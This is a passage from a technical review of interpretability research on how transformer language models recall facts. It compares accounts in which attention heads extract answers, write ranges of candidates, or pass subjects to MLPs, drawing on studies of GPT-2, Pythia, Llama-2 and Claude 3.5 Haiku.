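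*Beyond Importance* (2026) measured how much GPT-2 small's prediction changes when a component's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt. For a late attention layer, the effect was about a fifth as large when the two prompts shared a subject (0.014 instead of 0.067), while sharing a relation made little difference. *Beyond Importance* interprets this as consistent with retrieval from the subject. But if the layer wrote only the requested fact, its output should also differ between "X is a citizen of" and "X performs", so swapping one for the other should have changed the prediction more than it did.

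Another limitation is that Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly. This excluded the cases where attention is most likely to have extracted the wrong fact. For example, if a model says that Marie Curie was born in France, attention may have written a country associated with her instead of her country of birth. Their results are good evidence that attention often promotes the requested answer strongly, but they don't show that it promotes little else.

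### How early layers look up an athlete's sport

The evidence for enrichment is stronger, partly because of *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by a team at Google DeepMind. The team studied how Pythia-2.8b recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They chose athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with an example about the golfer Tiger Woods.

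By about layer 6, a linear readout of the vector at the athlete's last name token could identify the sport with roughly 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell only slightly when the prompt contained nothing but the athlete's name. The model therefore retrieves the sport while processing the name, whether or not a question about it follows.

The later attention heads do little further processing. The most important, head 20 in layer 16, attends mostly to the last token of the name. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with a fixed linear map, built from this head's weights and the output weights for the three sports, reduced accuracy only from 100% to 98%. Several other heads also contribute, but much of their effect comes from reading what head 20 had already written at the name.

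This is close to Geva and colleagues' account, but it doesn't show that the head extracts only the requested fact. The team used only prompts about sports, so they could not tell whether the head would also write "basketball" when the prompt was about Michael Jordan's country. They also measured each component's effect on the difference between two sports' scores, so any increase shared by both cancels out. They suspect that the golf example raises the scores of all sports.

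To look up an athlete's sport, the model has to link Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan to basketball without also linking the name Michael Duncan to it, so it has to respond to the combination of first and last name, as a logical AND does. The team found that attention in the first two layers brings the name's tokens together, and MLPs 2 to 6 do most of the lookup. For two-token names, these five MLPs alone identified the sport with 86% accuracy.

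Google DeepMind's researchers then tested whether single neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, perform the AND. For a neuron with activation $n$, let $A$ mean that the first name is Michael and $B$ that the surname is Jordan. They calculated

$$E[n \mid A,B] - E[n \mid \neg A,B] - E[n \mid A,\neg B] + E[n \mid \neg A,\neg B]$$

This measure is zero if the neuron only adds up evidence from the two names, and positive if it responds especially to the pair. By this measure, neurons that both performed the AND and wrote directly to head 20 supplied only about 23% of the combined-name signal that reached it (the median across athletes). Most of the signal depended on intermediate steps across several MLPs.

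The early MLPs must do more than scramble each name into an arbitrary code for later MLPs to look up. If they only did that, a classifier shouldn't be able to predict the sport until the lookup begins. But a classifier was already right about 50% of the time on the combined name tokens, compared with 33% by chance, and it improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Some scrambling may still occur.

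Enrichment may consist of many partly separate lookups that write to the same vector, since the model doesn't seem to retrieve everything about a person at once. The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. A neuron's importance for one fact barely predicted its importance for another.

Newer studies support the early lookup, though not its details. In 2025, Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread traced the same Michael Jordan prompt through an 18-layer model and also found a complex set of mechanisms at "Jordan". One component already recognised the full name in layer 1. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar division of labour between attention and MLPs in a model that fills in masked words rather than writing left to right. Restoring the first attention layer alone recovered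 0.24 of the effect on the answer, restoring MLPs 1 to 8 alone recovered 0.78, and restoring both recovered 0.94, as expected if the MLPs look up facts using information that attention has first brought together.

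## Do some attention heads write many answers that fit the relation?

Geva and colleagues decoded whole attention layers and checked whether the top word was the model's answer. Chughtai and colleagues decoded individual heads in Pythia-2.8b, split each head's output by the tokens it came from, and scored wrong answers as well as the right one. They concluded that some heads write facts about the subject whatever the prompt asks, while others write many answers that fit the relation whatever the subject. On this account, the right answer scores highest because both groups promote it. For the Colosseum prompt, some heads would promote Italy and Rome, others would promote Italy, Spain and Egypt, and Italy would have the highest total without any head having to single it out.

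### Sorting heads by where the answer comes from

The ten relations in the study include capital cities, athletes' sports, companies' products and the main macronutrient in a food, with 6 to 15 subjects for each. Chughtai and colleagues put "Fact:" before every prompt, which slightly improved the model's performance. They required the right answer to be among the model's ten highest logits, and it had the highest logit on nearly all of the 106 prompts.

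To classify a head for a given relation, they measured how much it adds to the right answer's logit from the subject tokens and from the relation tokens. They averaged each amount over all the prompts with that relation and took the ratio:

$$\rho(h) = \frac{\text{average of } \sum_{j \in \text{subject}} c_{h,j}(a)}{\text{average of } \sum_{j \in \text{relation}} c_{h,j}(a)}$$

Here $a$ is the right answer and $c_{h,j}(a)$ is what head $h$ adds to $a$'s logit from position $j$. Heads with a ratio above 10 are subject heads, heads with a ratio below 1/10 are relation heads, and the rest are mixed heads. On the Colosseum prompt, L23H22 (head 22 in layer 23) adds about three times as much to the logit for "Italy" from the subject as from the relation, so it is a mixed head.

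Among the ten heads that contribute most on each prompt, 37% are subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. The balance varies with the relation. Seven of the top ten heads for sports are mixed, compared with four for countries.

Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary and that the boundary of the mixed class is fuzzy. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), a study of continued training, uses the same three classes but defines them by which tokens a head attends to. In Pythia-2.8b the two definitions mostly agree, since heads tend to attend to the tokens they draw the answer from.

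The ratio involves only the right answer, so a head can count as a relation head without raising any wrong answers. Evidence that relation heads write many answers therefore has to come from decoding their outputs.

### Subject heads misfire

Chughtai and colleagues tested what a subject head can write by applying its value and output matrices directly to the vector at the subject's last token, as if the head attended only to that token. Each head specialised in certain kinds of fact. L21H9 produces "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "soccer" for David Beckham, "tennis" for Roger Federer and "fight" for the Colosseum. L17H2 produces "USA" and "Chicago" for Jordan, and "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum. L22H17 is narrower, producing "basketball" for Jordan but nothing clear for Beckham.

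Some of these associations are false. L16H12 produces "Swedish" for Niels Bohr, who was Danish, and L17H17 produces "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, apparently because of the country of Jordan. So these heads write what the model associates with a name, whether or not it is true of the person.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, a subject head writes the same attributes whichever relation the prompt names. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one subject head still adds noticeably to the logit for "basketball". They call this misfiring and use it to explain some odd words near the top of the model's final ranking. For example, given "Michael Jordan plays in the league called the", the model ranks "United States" 6th, above "NFL" at 9th.

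When a head misfires, it writes members of S that the prompt does not call for, which is claim 3 at the level of single heads. But the relation could still control how much each head writes. When Chughtai and colleagues varied the relation in prompts about Jordan, the subject heads always attended to him significantly. L22H17's attention to him stayed about the same, but L17H2 attended to him more for relations whose answer is a country or a city. Geva and colleagues' extraction account predicts this dependence on the relation. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases, all involving countries, and judged the mechanism relatively unimportant.

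The relation seems to affect attention to the subject much more in newer models. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" after five worked examples. In each layer, it measured every head's share of the attention from the last token to the subject. Changing the relation altered these shares far more than changing the year did, at every layer.

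They then selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject responded most to a change of relation and removed only what those heads brought from the subject. The top prediction changed on 52% to 67% of the prompts that the models had answered correctly. Removing similarly large contributions from randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed the top prediction on only 8% to 12% of these prompts.

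These findings are compatible with misfiring. A head might write "basketball" whenever it attends to Michael Jordan, but attend to him much less when the prompt asks for his country. The mixture that reaches the last token would then still favour the requested fact, even though no head adapts what it writes to the question. Elhelo and Geva found that heads promoted capitals even for texts that did not ask for one, which suggests the same arrangement. Niwa and colleagues did not decode what the heads wrote, so it is unclear how often these models promote irrelevant facts.

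### Relation heads, mixed heads and MLPs

A relation head attends to words such as "country" and raises the scores of many answers of that type. On prompts about capital cities, the strongest relation heads raise the scores of a range of cities by amounts that hardly vary with the country in the prompt. Each head raises some cities more than others, but the cities it raises most are the same for Brazil as for Spain. It raises the right answer about as much as the wrong answers it raises most.

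Such heads might still depend on the subject in a way that their direct effect on the logits doesn't show. To test this, Chughtai and colleagues took the outputs of the top five relation heads on one prompt and inserted them into a prompt with the same relation but a different subject. If the heads were supplying something specific to LeBron James, replacing their outputs with those from a prompt about Tom Brady should have made the model worse at naming James's sport.

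After the swap, average performance did not fall for sports. For countries, the average log probability of the right answer did not fall, but its lead over the other prompt's answer shrank slightly. The heads therefore depend very little on the subject, at least for these relations. The swap cannot show how many answers the heads write, because a head that wrote only the word "sport" would give the same result.

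Mixed heads combine the two roles. They write mainly the right answer and related words from the subject tokens, and they write a range of answers of the right type from the relation tokens.

The MLPs at the prediction position behave much like relation heads. Their summed output raises many members of R, but raises the right answer less than other members. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the fifty tokens that the MLPs promote most include Niger, Georgia, Haiti, Nepal and "Burk" (the beginning of Burkina Faso), but not France. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that the MLPs respond to what the relation heads write, or to the relation itself, but they didn't test either explanation.

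This covers only part of what the MLPs do. When Chughtai and colleagues swapped all the MLP outputs at the last token between athletes, average performance on sports again did not drop. For some other relations, the MLPs' output affected later layers differently depending on the subject, but they do not explain why.

### How the right answer wins

Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if it meets three conditions:

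1. Several components each directly raise the right answer's mean-centred logit, independently of one another.
2. The components do different things, which means that they raise meaningfully different sets of words.
3. Their contributions reinforce each other on the right answer, even if some components would rank another word first on their own.

The second condition excludes a model that merely becomes more confident by running two copies of the same component. For example, they describe a network that has to say whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the multiples of 6, which would not be additive. Or it could add 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is divisible by 2, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always subtract 1.5. Neither test is enough on its own, so 4, which passes only the first, scores −0.5, while 6 passes both and scores 0.5.

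The mixed head L22H15 shows the same effect on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The table shows how much the head adds to three logits. I estimated the subject's contribution to "games" by subtracting the relation's contribution from the whole head's.

| Source | basketball | games | sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject tokens | 0.397 | about 0.27 | 0.344 |
| Relation tokens | 1.026 | 1.082 | 0.990 |
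| Whole head | 1.427 | 1.354 | 1.340 |

The relation tokens favour "games" over "basketball" by 0.056. The subject tokens favour "basketball" by about 0.13, which is enough to put it first. (The columns don't add up exactly because the head also draws a little from other tokens.)

Since softmax turns differences between logits into ratios of probabilities, this head's final lead of 0.073 makes "basketball" only about 1.08 times as likely relative to "games". Other mixed heads raise a different word most. L17H30 adds 1.716 to "players" and 0.782 to "basketball", which is only its 35th-highest word, while L18H25 raises "skating" most. The model answers correctly because these heads all raise "basketball" but differ in which other words they raise. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that the wrong candidates do little harm, provided that the right answer ends up far enough ahead.

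The heads' contributions are less independent than the first condition implies. L16H20 and L21H9 are both subject heads for sports, and Google DeepMind's team found that L21H9, among other heads, relies on what L16H20 has already written at the athlete's name. The two heads' contributions add at the last token, but removing L16H20 would weaken L21H9's contribution. The case for independence is stronger between heads of different types than between heads of the same type.

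### How much each mechanism contributes

Across the dataset, subject heads supply 18% of the correct answer's final logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares exclude several suppressive components.

Relation heads and MLPs together supply more than half of the push towards the right answer, "Italy", but neither group favours it over other countries. The subject heads, and the part of the mixed heads' output that depends on the subject, have to distinguish Italy from the rest.

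The balance between mechanisms varies across relations. Chughtai and colleagues measured this by cutting each mechanism's direct path to the logits, and the table gives the resulting percentage increase in loss for the eight relations they report.

| Relation | Original loss | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | 0.68 | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
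| Landmark's country | 0.51 | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| Capital city | 1.41 | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| Athlete's league | 1.58 | 170% | 97% | 186% | 105% |
| Professor's university | 0.62 | 128% | 503% | 79% | 714% |
| Food's macronutrient | 1.60 | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |
| Product's company | 0.75 | 112% | 578% | 146% | 249% |
| Person's country | 1.16 | 197% | 235% | 101% | 256% |

Every cut does some harm, as the additive account predicts, but the effect of relation heads ranges from 11% for macronutrients to 710% for landmarks. For macronutrients, the typical probability of the right answer falls only from about 20% to 17%. An average share such as 24% is a poor guide to any single relation.

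Cutting relation heads increases the loss more than cutting subject heads for six of the eight relations, even though relation heads don't distinguish Italy from Egypt. This is because the loss depends on the right answer's probability among all the words in the vocabulary, so Italy also has to score higher than words that aren't countries. Google DeepMind's team noticed that without a worked example, Pythia-2.8b gave significant probability to "his" or "her" where a sport should have come. Raising the scores of all sports makes such words less likely, even though it doesn't separate basketball from baseball.

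### When the relation tokens already know the subject

Splitting a head's output by source token shows which positions the head read from, but not where the information at those positions originated. For L22H15, the part of the output that comes from the relation tokens ranks "basketball" second in the prompt about Michael Jordan, "baseball" second in the prompt about the baseball player Mike Trout, and "football" first in the prompt about the American footballer Tom Brady. The words "plays the sport of" are identical in all three prompts, so earlier layers must have moved information about the athlete into those positions. Chughtai and colleagues call this subject-to-relation propagation.

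To measure it, they stopped all the relation tokens except the last from attending to the subject, then decoded the relation part of six mixed heads on three prompts each. The right answer dropped in the ranking in 11 of the 18 cases, rose in 3 and did not move in 4. For L21H23 on the Colosseum prompt, Italy fell from rank 0 to rank 77. The average drop was 167 places, but it was only 9 without one case in which the answer was already below rank 22,000.

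After the block, basketball moved up from rank 1 to 0 in L22H15 for Jordan, baseball moved down from 1 to 3 for Trout, and football moved down from 0 to 9 for Brady. We would expect these ranks if the relation tokens now produced the same list for every athlete, with basketball at the top. That would make Jordan an easy case for addition, since this head would rank basketball first regardless of the athlete.

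Propagation matters even more in Pythia-6.9b, where it affects L26H6, the most important relation head for many of these prompts. This head attends only to the relation, but it favours each player's own sport unless researchers block attention from the relation tokens to the subject. Chughtai and colleagues propose that an earlier subject head moves facts about the player, including the sport, into the residual stream at the word "sport". L26H6 would then read those facts there and boost the player's own sport in addition to the usual range of sports.

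L26H6 writes many answers but still favours the right one, so its output partly supports both claim 1 and claim 2. It also shows a weakness in the 10-to-1 ratio, by which L26H6 counts as a relation head even though some of what it writes is about the subject. The same kind of propagation could partly explain an earlier result in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, where attention ranked the right answer first for about 30% of prompts even when the last token could not attend to the subject. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that their set of mechanisms may not be universal, and they expect more sophisticated circuits in larger models.

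### A list of answers, or only a topic?

The phrase "relation heads write many countries" can mislead, because the words these heads promote most seem to be related to countries in general rather than names of countries. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the top relation head's four highest words are "territory", "territories", "countries" and "country". Its highest-ranked country name is England, at rank 4, and France is at rank 10. The second relation head promotes "abroad" most, and also promotes "expatriate", "passport" and "embassy". Its highest-ranked country name is France, at rank 13.

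Other relations give similar results:

- **Capital cities.** For "England has the capital city of", the top head promotes "city", "metropolitan" and "urban" before it reaches London at rank 7. In the second head, London is the only city name among the 49 words that Chughtai and colleagues show from its top 50.
- **Sports.** The top head for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" puts "games" first. It then mixes sports with other things that one can play, so that "violin" comes just above "basketball". Another relation head promotes chess, opera, guitar and JavaScript.
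- **Universities.** For Stephen Hawking, forms of "university" and "college" lead, and Cambridge appears at rank 22.

The top head for the Eiffel Tower has about sixteen countries in its top 50, all in Europe or North America except Australia. These seem to be countries that English text mentions often.

A head could produce all of this without containing any list. Suppose that its output $C$ points along a single direction $k$ that stands for the topic of countries, so that $C = \alpha k$. The contribution to the logit of any word $v$ is then

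$$c(v) = \frac{\alpha\,(u_v \cdot k)}{\sigma}$$

where $u_v$ is the word's unembedding vector and $\sigma$ the normalisation factor. Every word rises in proportion to its overlap with the topic. One would expect "country" to come first, typical countries to beat obscure ones, "passport" to get something, and the order to be the same for every subject. The relation heads show each of these features. A stored list of countries would more naturally put names above "territory" and leave out "passport".

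A wider sample supports this reading for at least one head, L13H31, which is important for both sports and countries. Chughtai and colleagues decoded it on 10,000 prompts from CounterFact. Its top words were mostly "locations", "places", "cities" and similar terms, with only a few countries. They labelled the head a specialist in location and position, and suggest it helps with sports because many sports' names can begin the name of a place, as in "basketball stadium".

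Whether a head writes a topic or a list may not affect the final prediction, since Spain's logit rises either way. But it matters for whether attention gathers all the answers, because a head that writes a topic raises each country's logit only as far as that country's vector overlaps with the topic, and some may hardly rise.

The study can't rule this out because it scored only selected members of R, taken from lists that Chughtai and colleagues generated with GPT-4 and filtered by hand. The list for the Sydney Opera House has 56 wrong countries in roughly alphabetical order and ends at Romania, so it leaves out Spain, Turkey and Vietnam. The country list for the Eiffel Tower also leaves out Burkina Faso, the MLPs' second-highest token for that prompt.

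If one part of Pythia-2.8b raises something like a list of countries from every continent, the published tables suggest it is more likely the MLPs than attention. Most of the MLPs' top fifty tokens for the Eiffel Tower are country names or the beginnings of them. Many are countries that English text mentions less often, and the word "country" is not in the top fifty.

Yao and colleagues found both kinds of output among the relation heads of a smaller model, GPT-2 medium. For "The official language of France is", head L14H13 writes "language" and "Language", while L7H14 writes the names of several languages, such as "Arabic". They suspect that L7H14 activates a later head that reads from "France". If so, its list of languages would serve a purpose other than directly promoting an answer.

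They also found that removing a head that reads from the subject made "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" more likely, while removing a relation head made "a" and "that" more likely. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' account, in which the relation makes the answer a language and the subject makes it French. But this is a single example, and removing a head that wrote only the topic of language could have had the same effect.

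### A check that does not rely on word scores

Most of this evidence comes from direct logit attribution, but Huang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with InversionView, which interprets a head's output by generating other inputs that produce nearly the same output. They studied the 25 heads in GPT-2 XL that most often made a large contribution at the last token.

Six of the heads carried almost only the relation. In all the matching inputs for one of them, L24H24, something was "developed by" someone, regardless of the product. Five other heads almost always carried information about the subject, such as "Czech-related" or "Nokia". The remaining fourteen carried the subject on some prompts, the relation on others, and occasionally both.

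The output of heads that read from the subject generally did not depend on the question. For example, when one head wrote "soccer" for a prompt that asked for a sport, the closest matching input was about which language someone speaks. Different heads could also carry different facts about the same person. For the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, one head's output encoded "economist" and another's encoded a language or nationality from the region around Austria.

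InversionView gives evidence for subject heads, relation heads and misfiring in a second model, using a different method. It doesn't show whether relation heads write answers, because a vector shared by inputs with the same relation could hold a list of companies, the topic of companies or just the phrase "developed by". Huang and colleagues note that direct logit attribution often also reveals the information they found in these heads, which makes earlier results on factual recall more trustworthy.

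For this check, Huang and colleagues accepted looser matches than in their other experiments because the model that generates inputs produced too few close ones. This makes the readings coarser.

Chughtai and colleagues set out to show that several mechanisms exist, and they do not claim to have found all of them. They saw all three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, but checked those models only briefly, on sports and countries. Their main plots mostly cover common words. For rarer kinds of answer, they report that the additive picture still holds but that individual heads often give a weaker signal.

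## Does attention carry the subject and leave the answer to the MLPs?

On a rival account, attention only carries the subject. For "The capital of France is", attention copies "France" to the prediction position, where an MLP turns it into "Paris". Researchers compare this to a mathematical function, with attention passing the argument (France) and the MLP applying the function (capital of). On this account, attention writes neither a range of answers nor the requested one, because no answer exists at the prediction position until an MLP produces it.

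Even so, attention has to carry the relation as well as the subject, or the MLP would have no information for choosing "capital of" over "language of".

### From Poland to Warsaw

The account comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They gave GPT-2 medium one worked example, about Somalia, then asked for the capital of Poland and applied the logit lens after each of the 24 layers. The top token was "Poland" at layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. Most of the models they tested, which ranged from 124 million to 176 billion parameters, showed the same pattern of the country followed by the capital. When the prompt stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, "Warsaw" became the top token at layer 16, without "Poland" ranking top first.

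The MLP in layer 19 made the switch, since the stream still decoded to "Poland" just before it. Merullo and colleagues saved that MLP's output vector. They then gave the model nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which makes "China" the likely next word but gives no hint about capitals, and replaced the outputs of the last six MLPs with the saved vector. The right capital became the top token for 21.3% of countries, and its typical rank improved from about 10th to 3rd. The vector had no real effect in about 37% of cases, and the procedure worked less well in GPT-J.

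A vector taken from a question about Poland can therefore produce "Beijing". It can't do so by containing Beijing. If the stream is $x$ and the saved vector $o$, the logit of a word $v$ becomes

$$\frac{u_v \cdot x + u_v \cdot o}{\sigma}$$

where $u_v$ is the word's unembedding vector and $\sigma$ the normalisation factor. Apart from changes in $\sigma$, the second term is the same whether the stream holds China or Poland. The vector can raise capitals as a class above countries, but the preference for Beijing over Warsaw has to come from $x$, or from later attention layers.

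Suppose a stream about China gives "China" a score of 10, "Beijing" 7 and "Warsaw" 4 (the numbers are invented), and the vector adds 4 to every capital. Beijing then wins with 11, and Warsaw would win in the same way if the stream were about Poland. This is very close to the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues, with an MLP raising the scores of many capitals and the subject determining which one wins. It would also explain an error that Merullo and colleagues report, in which the model gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia.

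The two-stage pattern doesn't appear for every relation. It was absent on average when GPT-2 medium named a person's nationality, a country's language or the kind of animal something is, although the model got more than 70% of the nationality and language questions right. Several subjects can share an answer in these relations, as they can in "is in the country of", since Italy has many landmarks. The Colosseum prompt may therefore be a poor candidate for argument passing.

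Merullo and colleagues also removed MLPs, starting from the last layer. In the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, removing 24 of them cut accuracy by 73%, to 1%, on a task that required changing a word such as "brown" to "Brown". When the model only had to copy the word unchanged, accuracy fell by 17%. The results for capitals followed the same trend. Models need MLPs to produce words that aren't in the prompt, but this experiment can't show that they need them at the prediction position, because it removed the MLPs at every position.

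### What the heads pass on

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that pass the argument. They combined 15 countries with 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", to make 225 prompts without worked examples. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the country became prominent at layer 9 and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

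To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's output with its average over prompts about different countries, which removes the country's identity. Two heads, L9H8 and L10H0, mattered most for the right answer, and both attend mainly to the country. The more either head attended to the country, the further its output pointed along the country's unembedding vector (correlation 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0).

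Lv and colleagues conclude that these heads pass the country's name to the last token. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because everything a head writes from "France" grows with its attention to "France". A head that wrote "France", "Paris" and "French" together could give the same correlation.

L9H8 writes more than the country's name. Lv and colleagues applied its value and output matrices to countries' vectors and found correct capitals among the top five tokens. The matrices yielded some capitals even from the raw embeddings, before any layer had added facts to them. Lv and colleagues call this partial function application, and it resembles the mappings that Geva and colleagues found in the heads of GPT-2 XL. L10H0 has no such mapping. It is active on many tasks, including questions about which company developed a product, while L9H8 is inactive on those questions.

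So attention can recall facts about a subject as well as move the subject, rather than leaving all recall to the MLPs. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, argues that any learned linear map can store associations and retrieve them when given the right input, and a head's value and output matrices form such a map. MLPs have more capacity for this, with roughly twice as many parameters as attention in a typical transformer.

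In principle, attention could select the answer as well as carry the subject. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a one-layer model with no MLPs that always recalls the right attribute in an artificial language, using one head for the subject and another for the relation. Ravfogel and colleagues also construct attention layers that filter a set of candidate answers down to the requested one. Both designs were worked out by hand, so they don't show whether training produces anything similar.

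### What the MLP adds

To see what the MLPs do with the heads' outputs, Lv and colleagues approximated each MLP's output at the last token as

$$\tilde{m}^{(l)} = b^{(l)} + \sum_h w^{(l,h)} a^{(l,h)} + w^{(l,r)} r^{(l)}$$

where $a^{(l,h)}$ is the output of head $h$ in the same layer, $r^{(l)}$ is the stream entering the layer, and each $w$ is a single number. The vector $b^{(l)}$ is the remainder, the part that doesn't come from rescaling what was already there. A positive weight means that the MLP adds more of what a head wrote, and a negative weight means that it cancels some of it.

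In layer 9, head L9H8 had the highest weight, 0.08. Lv and colleagues infer that the MLP makes this head's output stand out. But a weight of 0.08 is a boost of only 8%, while the MLP cancelled 64% of L9H11's output. Cancelling other heads' outputs may matter more than amplifying L9H8's.

In layer 10, the country was still ahead after attention, but the capital had overtaken it after the MLP. Yet when Lv and colleagues decoded the MLP's output alone, both words had a probability of about zero, so a study that relied on the logit lens would have missed the MLP's role.

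They looked instead at direction. They projected the remainder onto the plane that contains the unembedding vectors of the country and its capital, then compared it with the line from one to the other, $u_{\text{Paris}} - u_{\text{France}}$. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.946. For the MLP's whole output it was only 0.361. The remainder therefore pushes the stream away from the country and towards the capital. (Projecting onto a plane makes high values easier to get. For a single country, a random vector would reach 0.946 about one time in ten.)

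The remainder is a single vector fitted to all the prompts, so it is the same for France as for Japan. Like the vector that Merullo and colleagues moved between prompts, it can favour capitals over countries but can't favour Paris for one prompt and Tokyo for another. If the approximation is good, the information that singles out Paris was already in the stream before the MLP in layer 10, and that MLP doesn't look up the capital of France. L9H8 may have written the information, or the vectors for France and Paris may overlap.

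Lv and colleagues report that their approximation of the MLP outputs has errors of about 1%, but they divide the typical error in one dimension by the length of the whole vector. If they calculated that typical error by averaging over GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, as is usual, the error vector for layer 10 would be about 27% as long as the MLP's output. The approximation could then be missing a lookup specific to each country. But replacing the real MLP outputs with the approximations hardly changed the right capital's average logit (the two versions gave 13.08 and 13.15). They don't report the logits of wrong capitals, so we can't tell whether the right capital's lead over them changed.

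The results for the larger models are similar but less uniform. The table shows how closely the remainder matched the direction from the country to the capital in the layers that Lv and colleagues chose.

| Model | Layer | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10 | 0.946 |
| GPT-2 medium | 15 | 0.661 |
| GPT-2 large | 27 | 0.821 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19 and 22 | 0.882 and 0.772 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 19 and 22 | 0.816 and 0.864 |
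| OPT-1.3B, one prompt about England | 20 | 0.1 |

OPT-1.3B is an exception, because its MLP pushed the stream from "England" towards "not" (0.778) instead of "London", which would fit a continuation such as "the capital of England is not". Lv and colleagues accept that an MLP's role has to be determined separately for each model and sometimes for each prompt.

The word order may also make this account look stronger than it is. In "the capital of France is", the word "capital" comes before "France", so the vector at "France" may already favour its capital before the last token attends to it. When Lv and colleagues used "France's capital is" instead, the same heads mattered and the similarity was almost unchanged, at 0.944. But the country's probability at layer 9 fell from about 50% to 5%, and the top token there was usually "located". So how clearly the "France" stage appears depends heavily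 on the wording.

### The last layer lowers the right answer

In GPT-2 small, the capital's probability fell sharply in the last layer, to an average of 5.53%. Merullo and colleagues had described the final layers as leaving the answer unchanged, but they tracked its rank, which can stay the same while its probability drops.

Lv and colleagues found two causes. Most heads in the last layer attend to the first token of the prompt, whatever it is, and some of them write common tokens such as "and", "a" and the full stop. The last MLP then moves the residual stream towards an average of the vocabulary, weighted by how often each word occurs. They undid the first effect by making the heads attend only to the last token, and the second by subtracting the MLP's remainder. Together these changes raised the probability of the right capital to 25.93%.

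They interpret the suppression as protection against overconfidence, because a confident wrong answer incurs a high training loss. A simpler possibility is that many sentences beginning "the capital of France is" continue with "not", "the" or "located", and the last layer restores those options. Either way, a push towards common words should lower the probabilities of all capitals together and leave their order mostly unchanged. The last layer would then explain why candidates end up with low probabilities, but not why Paris ranks above Lyon.

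In both Llama-2 models, the last MLP still made the right answer less likely, but the last layer's attention heads made it more likely. The chat version, which was further trained on dialogue and human feedback, assigned the capital a final probability of 76.60%, compared with 29.11% for the base version.

Two other heads in GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10, mainly suppress the country's name. A model that copies "France" to the prediction position presumably needs some way to avoid outputting it.

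### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar separation of argument and function in a newer model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers approximated the model's MLPs with 30 million features, few of which are active at once and many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. An attribution graph shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and the output.

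In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, and "capital" features feed a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital". Both branches feed "say Austin". A feature sums its inputs and activates only if the total passes a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 5 and each branch supplies 3. Neither branch would activate "say Austin" alone, but together they would. An MLP can thus respond to the combination of Texas and capital, whereas separate contributions to a logit can only add up.

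Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph by changing features in the real model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" produced completions that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the state works as a replaceable argument, though the graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

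*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) repeated the comparison of Dallas and Oakland. Features that carried over from one city to the other were mostly in early layers, at layer 6.3 on average, while features that promote a particular output were at layer 16.4 on average. This is consistent with the model producing the answer in a late step.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to an 18-layer model completing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and finds a more additive process. One path runs from "sport" to "say a sport" features, which raise the scores for basketball, football and other sports. Another runs from Jordan's name to features about basketball, which raise the score for "basketball" and lower the score for "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly reduced the "basketball" score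 but had much less effect on the other path. Some of the Jordan features also affected the "basketball" score through attention alone, without passing through another MLP.

Neither graph can show why attention moved the information it did. The method records where each head attended on the original prompt and keeps those weights fixed, even during the interventions. If the word "capital" caused certain heads to attend to Dallas and fetch facts about its state, the graph would show information flowing from "Dallas" but not that "capital" started the flow. Under direct extraction, the relation plays exactly this role, and Niwa and colleagues found that it does affect which heads read from the subject. The Dallas graph is therefore evidence for a combining step in the MLPs, but it can't be evidence against extraction by attention. It is also one of the method's successes, since Lindsey and colleagues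 got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

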